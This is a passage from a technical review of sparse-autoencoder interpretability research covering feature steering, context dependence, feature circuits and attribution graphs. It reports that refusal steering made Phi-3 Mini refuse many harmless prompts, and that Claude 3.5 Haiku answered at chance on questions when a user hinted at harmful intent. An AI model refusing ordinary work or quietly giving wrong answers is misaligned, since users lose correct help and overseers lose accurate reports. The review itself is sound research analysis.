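Later work gives the output score mixed support. *From Input to Output* compared it with a filter based on the paper's own descriptions of each feature's input and output. With results combined across all possible levels of strictness, for 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma model, this two-sided filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. Filtering by output score therefore did about 6% worse than not filtering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a different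 weakness, in methods that choose features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. The highest-scoring features were not the best set for steering, and features with similar directions often steered about as well.

Better labels may matter more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag if its firing frequency in a post predicted whether the post had that tag. They also required an output score above 0.001 and at least 50 posts per tag, and kept the 50 best pairs. In several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but below prompting. When they scored only whether the concept appeared in the answer, features and prompts did nearly the same.

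Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so a close match between a feature and a human label was itself a fairly good sign that the feature would steer towards that label. This seems to conflict with the failure of the reselected features in AxBench. One likely explanation is that AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen were free to keep only the closest matches.

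The comparison with LoRA favors the features because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, not on the forum tags. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with AxBench's labels, possibly because the tags are simpler.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability with steering performance across whole SAE dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each dictionary's interpretability score was the average detection score of its features' labels. Its steering score came from the AxBench procedure, applied to 100 features.

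They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of dictionaries that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before any selection of features, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steered better about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries (0.54) and slightly but not significantly negative among those with about 520 active features per token.

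Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. They measured confidence by the negative logarithm of the top token's probability. If amplification raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked features by the size of this change in either direction, tried several subsets, and kept the one that steered the model best.

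| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both kinds of selection helped, which supports the reply to AxBench. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% advantage for their method over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unselected baseline. Their method's results were on average about 30% better than the output score's. The advantage varied by architecture, and the output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture.

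After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. This shows that a dictionary's average label quality is a poor guide to how well its best features steer. It is not enough to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. The interpretability score still covers the whole dictionary, while the new steering score covers only the selected features, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether those features are easy to interpret. The 95% confidence intervals before and after selection (0.16 to 0.42 and −0.06 to 0.22) also overlap.

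### Side effects

Steering can produce the intended behaviour and still damage the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues from Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped each candidate in turn to a high value, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. They then clamped this feature to 10 or 12 on every prompt, keeping the reconstruction error.

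| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A rise in refusals of harmless prompts is unsurprising. The drop in knowledge and mathematics scores is harder to explain, because the researchers found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU, where each question has four options, it chose C far more often than any other letter. With a system prompt advising caution instead of steering, the model refused fewer harmful prompts (69.5%), but its MMLU score fell by less than one point.

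Amplifying a refusal feature can lower benchmark accuracy, but this effect does not seem specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features are entangled with the model's general abilities. Yet when they amplified a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even more than it did with the refusal feature. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also cut its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. In AxBench, answers similarly became less relevant to the instruction as the steering factor increased, across all the steering methods tested.

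The most likely common cause is the size of the push, which can crowd out the rest of the activation, as in the toy example. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this with an equally large push in a random direction. Without that control, we cannot tell from the losses what the refusal feature does at its ordinary strength, or whether the model uses it for anything besides refusal. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which they consider a drawback in a product but acceptable in an experiment on what a feature can cause.

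## Does a feature do the same thing in every context?

Most of the ablation and steering results so far are averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. For example, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with a fixed vector moved 29% to 43% of samples in the opposite direction to the intended one, even though the average effect had the right sign.

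In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for this kind of variation in dictionary features. They removed the same feature on many prompts, recorded how every logit changed, and checked whether the changes had a common pattern. They tested a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once. Each had about 65,000 features and was trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of the same model, Gemma-2-2B.

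### Comparing effects across prompts

For each prompt, the effect of removing a feature is a vector:

Δ = L(x̂ − f d) − L(x̂)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, f is the feature's activation, and d is its decoder direction. L is the rest of the model, which turns an activation into logits. Δ has about 256,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary. A negative entry means the feature was promoting that token.

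The edit always points along −d, but its effect can vary because L depends on the rest of the prompt. Guo and colleagues point out that the size of an ablation and the model's sensitivity to it can also vary together. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and the sensitivity is 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The effects are 0 and 6, which average 3, but multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives only 2, so one has to measure the effect on each prompt.

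To compare directions regardless of size, Hoang and colleagues scale every effect vector to length 1 and take the dot product of each pair. The average over all pairs is the similarity score. In this toy example there are three prompts, and the model's vocabulary has only "apple", "river" and "seven":

| Pattern | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Dot products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | (−2, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
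| Partial agreement | (−2, 0, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Same line, opposite signs | (−2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) | −1, 1, −1 | −0.33 |
| A different token each time | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A low score doesn't say what the effects look like instead, so the researchers try several descriptions in a fixed order and keep the first that fits:

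- The effects share a single direction, with a score of at least 0.80.
- They lie close to one line, or axis, with at least 15% of them pointing each way.
- They form two to four clusters, each with its own direction.
- They lie mostly in a subspace of two, three, four or eight dimensions, which holds at least 90% of their squared length.
- They vary around an average direction, and most of that variation fits in two to four dimensions.

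A feature that fits none of these gets a looser label if one applies, most often "diffuse", for effects spread over many dimensions. Otherwise, its shape is undefined. The analysis requires at least eight prompts with a measurable effect and uses at most 64.

### Features for facts and features for operations

Whether a feature should have the same effect in every context depends on its role. Hoang and colleagues borrow two terms from programming, where a value is stored information and a pointer gives the location of a value. They call a feature value-like if it relates to stable information, such as the country Paris is in, and pointer-like if it relates to an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt.

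They chose the value-like features with RAVEL, a test by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) of whether a method can separate one attribute of an entity from its others. The experimenter runs a model on a prompt about Paris but gives some of its features the values they have on a prompt about Tokyo. If those features encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The "cause" score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute switches, the "isolation" score is the share on which other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average. Unlike strong steering, the swap uses feature values that occur on some input.

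*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to SAEs by training a mask to choose which features to swap. For the city-country task, the mask selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU SAE's 12,900 features are about a fifth of its dictionary, so it's unlikely that each of them stores something about countries. The selected features are swapped together, so the method doesn't test any feature alone.

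The choice of features may also be unstable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on another SAE for the same layer. The final score barely varied (mean 0.706, standard deviation 0.001), while the cause score varied much more (mean 0.676, standard deviation 0.019). Since the final score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, the isolation score must have moved in the opposite direction. Different runs seem to balance the two scores differently, perhaps with different features.

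The pointer-like features came from four tasks with 50,000 prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly:

- In literal copying, the prompt repeats a random sequence of words, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- In word content, the prompt links sets of trigger words to arbitrary labels, and the model must give the label for the set it sees.
- In rule completion, the model applies a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
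- In translation, it follows a few examples to translate a new word. Hoang and colleagues treat this task as mixed, since it also needs stored vocabulary.

A feature qualified for a task if it was active just before the answer on at least 90% of the task's prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the task's templates. This gave 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs, with some features selected more than once. In the TopK SAE, for instance, four of the five copying features were also word-content features.

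This rule shows only that a feature is reliably active during an operation. A feature that marks the end of a question would satisfy the rule, and so would one that is active on almost any text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found many features in the same model that are active on more than a tenth of tokens (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025).

To test whether the features matter, Hoang and colleagues removed all of a task's selected features at once. They compared this with removing equally large sets of other features that were about as frequent and as strong, averaged over 20 random sets. Accuracy was 100% before any removal, because they had kept only correctly answered prompts. Each cell gives the accuracy after removing the selected features, then after removing the controls:

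| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word content | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Rule completion | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

The effects are far larger than those of the single-feature removals described earlier. Removing nine TopK features cut word-content accuracy to 18.4%. The weakest effect was on copying in the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for the controls.

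The controls are better than in many ablation studies, but they can't match the selected features perfectly. The selection took every feature that met the 90% thresholds, so each control must have been active less regularly than those thresholds required. The experiment also shows only that the nine features matter as a group. Some may contribute nothing, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the others help with the operation itself or with something more general, such as recognising that an answer comes next.

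### The shapes of the effects

Very few features in either group had the same effect everywhere:

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like selections | Value-like features |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Single direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Axis or several directions | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
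| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

The value-like total excludes 8,750 features without enough data. Among the rest, 14.0% had low-dimensional structure in the ReLU SAE, 36.3% in the TopK SAE and 30.3% in the Matryoshka SAE. Hoang and colleagues conclude that value-like features have more structured effects than pointer-like ones, but that neither group usually provides a stable direction for steering.

The second conclusion is safer, because the first depends on the number of prompts behind each label. A few effects can't spread over many dimensions. For example, a feature might have eight effects, each at right angles to all the others. These effects are as dissimilar as possible, with a similarity score of zero, but eight vectors always fit in eight dimensions. By the published thresholds, the feature therefore has an eight-dimensional subspace and counts as structured.

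Pointer-like features are active on nearly every prompt, so they should almost always have the full 64 effects. Many value-like features are active on few prompts, and a large number fell below the minimum of eight. More than two-thirds of the value-like features with low-dimensional structure are labelled as having three, four or eight dimensions. Hoang and colleagues don't report how many prompts those labels are based on, so some of the difference between the groups may be an artefact.

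The prompts also differ between the groups. The answers are random words in the copying task and countries in the city-country task, so the effects would probably vary more in the copying task whichever features were removed. Measuring the matched controls on the same prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the features, but the geometric analysis doesn't include those controls.

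Effects with an undefined shape can still have something in common. Suppose half of each effect's squared length lay along a shared direction and the other half were random. The score would be about 0.5, so the feature would fail the single-direction test, and the random half would make it fail the other strict tests too.

Small changes to irrelevant tokens could hide a consistent effect on the right answer, because the score weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 and shifts every other logit by 0.01 in a random direction. The squared length of the effect is 4 from "France" and about 25.6 from the other tokens, so the score is 4/29.6, or about 0.14. Yet on prompts where "France" is the leading answer, almost anyone would say that this feature promotes "France". Repeating the analysis on the few hundred most likely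 tokens would show how often the score misses a consistent effect in this way.

### A role that depends on the context

Even if the effects really are diffuse, a feature can still have a stable role. In the last row of the toy table, the three effects are perpendicular and the score is zero. Suppose the first prompt asks the model to copy "apple", the second "river" and the third "seven". Then removing the feature always lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 2, so the effect is the same relative to the prompt even though it falls on a different token each time.

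A feature that changes a model's confidence can perform the same operation on every prompt but affect the logits differently. Sun and colleagues found a pair of features near the end of Gemma-2-2B that affects how spread out the next-token probabilities are, largely through the normalisation before the output. Rescaling all the logits moves them in a different direction on each prompt because the logits themselves differ. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a one-dimensional subspace that influences whether a model follows its context or its prior knowledge, and the tokens this favours must also change with the prompt.

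This defence could also be made for a feature with no role, because its effects would be scattered too and one could always say afterwards that its role depends on the context. The claim becomes testable if we use it to predict the effect on each prompt in advance. For a copying feature, the prediction is that removing it lowers the logit of the word to be copied more than the logits of other words in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues calculated effect vectors that contain the numbers needed to test this, but they report only the vectors' shapes. The fall in accuracy when the features were removed together supports the prediction for the group, but not for single features.

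Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, came closer to such a test for single features. They gave Gemma 1 2B prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and averaged the activations at the arrows to get a vector for each task. They searched for a small set of SAE features that could replace this vector. One of the features they found was active on the "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears.

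An antonym feature's effect depends on the input word, since it should promote "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". Kharlapenko and colleagues amplified single features on prompts without examples and measured how much more probable the correct answers became. Most features that strongly affected one task had little effect on unrelated tasks, but translation tasks shared some features.

The features were selected for making the correct answers more probable, so part of the improvement on a feature's own task is a result of the selection. The weak effects on unrelated tasks are better evidence, because they were not a selection criterion.

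For a pointer, the strictest test is to move it to another prompt and see what it picks out there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this with whole activations instead of SAE features. In their example, one prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. Another pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the run on the first. Each account of what the activation carries predicts a different answer:

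| What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, here second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer, pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The models tested used a mixture of the first three. When the prompt contained 20 groups of two or more items, position governed the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A causal model combining all three predicted the next-token distributions with 95% agreement.

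A pointer-like SAE feature probably can't carry this information alone. It is active on nearly every prompt of its task, and its activation is a single number, which can't easily specify one of many possible words. It may work more like an instruction to copy, while other features specify what to copy. The features Hoang and colleagues studied may also act before the model has selected what to retrieve. They studied features after layer 12, while in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the information that selects the answer gathered at the final position in layers 16 to 18, though the tasks differ.

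A feature's label can also depend on the context. Sun and colleagues studied pairs of features with nearly opposite directions that seem to track the current topic. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered towards each feature in a pair and asked a judge model which feature's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the features take their meaning from the context, but it doesn't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise.

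## How do features act on one another in a computation?

A feature in the middle of a model works mostly through later layers, so researchers can find its role by tracing what activates it and which features it activates. They call such a chain a circuit. Early studies built circuits from attention heads or neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built them from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers.

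### Estimating an indirect effect

Marks and colleagues start with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m that measures the behaviour. Here m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose a feature has activation f₁ on the first input and f₂ on the second. Its indirect effect (IE) is the change in m when the experimenter runs the model on the first input but sets the feature to f₂:

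IE = m(first input, feature set to f₂) − m(first input)

Marks and colleagues set a feature to the value it takes on a similar sentence, rather than ablating it. When they have only one input, they set the feature to zero.

An exact measurement takes a separate run for every feature, and each Pythia dictionary has about 33,000 of them. A first-order estimate is much cheaper:

IE ≈ g × (f₂ − f₁)

The gradient g is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation rises slightly from f₁. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the estimate for all features at once.

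For example, suppose a plural feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and m depends on its activation f as follows:

m = −1 + 0.25f + ReLU(f − 2)

The last term represents a later feature that turns on only when f exceeds 2. At f = 0 the gradient is 0.25, so the estimated effect is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The actual effect is 3, because m rises from −1 to 2. The estimate leaves out the later feature because that feature is off at f = 0.

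Integrated gradients, a method that takes more compute, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. At ten evenly spaced points from 0.4 to 4, the gradient is 1.25 five times and 0.25 five times. The average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the activation change of 4 gives the correct effect of 3. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate in most of Pythia but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the average.

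### Building a sparse feature circuit

The method for building a circuit has four steps:

1. Rewrite the model's activations as features plus reconstruction errors. Each feature and each error, at each token position, becomes a node in a graph.
2. Estimate the indirect effect of every node and average it over many pairs of inputs.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect is larger than a threshold, in either direction.
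4. Estimate the effect that each connection between nodes carries, and keep the strong connections.

To test a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and run the model. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If m is 3 for the full model, 0.5 with everything averaged and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

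Marks and colleagues tested this on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. On average, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance on new sentences, whereas recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because an error node is a whole vector while a neuron is a single number. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell severely. The circuits started at layer 2, since earlier features mostly respond to particular words.

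The reverse test removes nodes from the feature circuits and leaves every reconstruction error in place, which avoids the problem with error nodes. Removing a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed to get the same result. So a few features can be necessary together, even though removing one feature often changes little.

A circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to label by hand, suggests how features help a model match a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to ignore "managers" and choose "does" over "do". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. On a second path, features that detect the start of the relative clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance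 on these sentences depends on nodes outside the circuit.

### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. They had trained the classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features, read examples of each, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

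They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. An ideal classifier would predict gender at 50%, the rate of guessing:

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
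| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier evidently depended on the features the researchers removed, and the labels were good enough to identify them. SHIFT also worked better than removing neurons, even though only the neuron method used balanced data.

It is less clear how far this extends to subtler concepts. A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too simple because features for specific tokens would be enough to solve it. Words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender almost everywhere in a biography. The experiment also removed 55 features at once, so it gives little evidence of how much any one of them mattered.

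### Attribution graphs

SAE features don't explain what the MLP layers between them compute. Transcoder features replace those layers, which makes the features' effects on one another easier to trace. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They substituted these features for the model's MLP layers and call the result a replacement model.

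The replacement model's errors grow from layer to layer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to predict, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original model. The corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. But it matches by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

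With these parts frozen, the total input to a feature t is a simple sum over earlier nodes:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier node s. The weight wₛₜ measures how strongly the directions s writes align with the encoder direction of t, after passing along the residual stream and through the frozen attention. Each term in the sum is an edge in the attribution graph. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives 3 from a Texas feature, 1 from a feature for capitals and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 3.5. Without the Texas feature it would be 0.5, so the graph predicts that the "Austin" feature would turn off.

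The same sum explains why some computations need intermediate features. Suppose a feature receives separate input from each number in an addition problem and should fire only when the numbers add up to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute to both pairs. If it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features that act like entries in a lookup table. One fires when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

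For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The answer's final digit clearly depends on these features, but assuming that the model adds the remaining digit to itself does not fully predict how.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

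Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

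An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes even after researchers prune the weak ones, so they group related features by hand. In one graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both the Texas features and the capital-name features led to features that promote "Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

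The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in Claude itself. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand. To inhibit a group, they clamped its features to a negative multiple of their original activations, a stronger intervention than ablation. Inhibiting the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group reduced the activity of the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

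They then replaced the middle step of the chain. They identified the California features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence than amplifying a single feature until the model talks about its concept. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model gave California's capital, so later layers must have combined the new state with the request for a capital. This is expected if the rest of the computation uses the middle group to identify the state. The experiment does not show that any one Texas feature has this role, since the researchers changed the whole group at once. Other swaps also worked, but some needed stronger activation, particularly when the new features didn't represent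 a US state.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works.

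Ameisen and colleagues give several measures of how well the replacement matches the original. Most of those below come from an 18-layer test model with 10 million features:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next token, without corrections | about 50% of prompts |
| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, compared with ablation in the real model | rank correlation 0.72 |
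| Effect of a perturbation one layer later, compared with the real model | cosine similarity about 0.8 |
| Normalised reconstruction error, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Normalised reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |

The 50% figure comes from prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate it. In one representative graph, the share of influence that could be traced from the output back to the prompt without passing through an error node was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer.

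The correlation of 0.72 suggests that the graphs are a useful guide to which features affect which. Long chains are less reliable because the differences between the two models compound from layer to layer. The direction of an effect becomes gradually less accurate, while its size can become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they were slightly less accurate about direction and made larger errors in size.

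A cross-layer feature can also hide steps. For an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version combined into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features in the ordinary transcoders activated one another in turn.

The follow-up experiments don't remove all of these doubts. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. Their technique also holds activations fixed up to that layer, so some effects on features in earlier layers match the graph automatically. Changes in the model's answer, such as the change to "Sacramento", are therefore more convincing than changes in intermediate features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) have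 since released *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding and testing such circuits.

### When attention does the important work

Attribution graphs computed with frozen attention don't show why a model attends to a particular earlier word. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread therefore added attributions for pairs of query-side and key-side features. These resemble the attention scores that Liu and Deng calculated from weights, but they apply to features active on a particular prompt.

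Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used such pairs to explain a change in how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Random guessing would give about the same accuracy, so the model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong answer.

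The information about the correct answer was still present, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. Certain attention heads normally use this feature to find the right option and carry its letter forward, but after a harmful statement they often attended to the wrong option instead.

The researchers traced this to one query-side feature. On ordinary text, the feature fires when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. Steering it negatively restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads produced the same result, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

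The refusal feature interacted with key-side features that detect harm. The score for one such pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. A low score reduces attention to the option on which the harm feature is active. In a typical head of this kind, the refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy, though it should have if that were the whole mechanism. Increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that several features across many layers may detect harm, while the refusal signal is concentrated in one. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

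So a single feature can have a large and specific effect, even in a production model, although the features that work with it may be spread out. The post describes its results as preliminary. It reports no comparison with equally strong steering of other query-side features, which would help show how unusual this feature is.

### Groups of features that fire together

Some features have to be grouped because the dictionary divides a concept more finely than the task requires. In a prompt containing "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for that word in different cases and contexts. All three promoted the same later features, since the task depended only on the word beginning with D. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features tended to become less general as the dictionary grew.

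Deng, Hu and colleagues automated part of the grouping in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026). They ran Gemma-2-2B on prompts about country facts, translation and verb forms, and took the five most active SAE features at each token in each layer. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and treated each connected set as a group.

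One group represented China, for example, and another the request for a country's language. With the China group at zero and the Nigeria group amplified, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. The researchers could change the concept, the relation or both:

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
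| Country facts, best single features | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translation, groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb forms, groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Groups of features controlled the answer more reliably than single features, but a single feature still produced the intended answer at least three-quarters of the time. Deng and colleagues chose each single feature by how much removing it changed the output. The groups had the advantage of a larger edit, so it would be fairer to compare each group with a single feature amplified to match the total size of the group's edit, or with a random group of the same size.

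Features grouped by correlation do not necessarily form a circuit. Suppose two features fire only on the word "China", one with activation 5 and the other with activation 2. Their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, whether or not the first affects the second. Since the residual stream carries information forward, a chain of such features across layers may be a single signal that each layer's SAE encodes again. Editing the chain would then mean editing the same signal many times.

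Deng and colleagues still had to choose by hand which groups represented each concept and relation. For countries, they picked groups whose removal changed the answers in the expected way, which makes success in later tests more likely, but they did test the groups on a new prompt format. Removing the country groups had fairly specific effects, leaving accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verb forms, and at 93% on translation. Removing the verb-form groups had less specific effects and lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

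For broader concepts, the groups can be very large. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, removed 2,529 Gemma features whose activity rose with how story-like a text was. This worsened the model's predictions more when the text was more story-like (a correlation of 0.86, versus 0.07 for random sets of the same size). But they didn't match the random features to the selected ones in frequency or strength of activation, so many of the random features may have been inactive. Some of the selected features also seemed to detect only punctuation.

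### Following grammatical number

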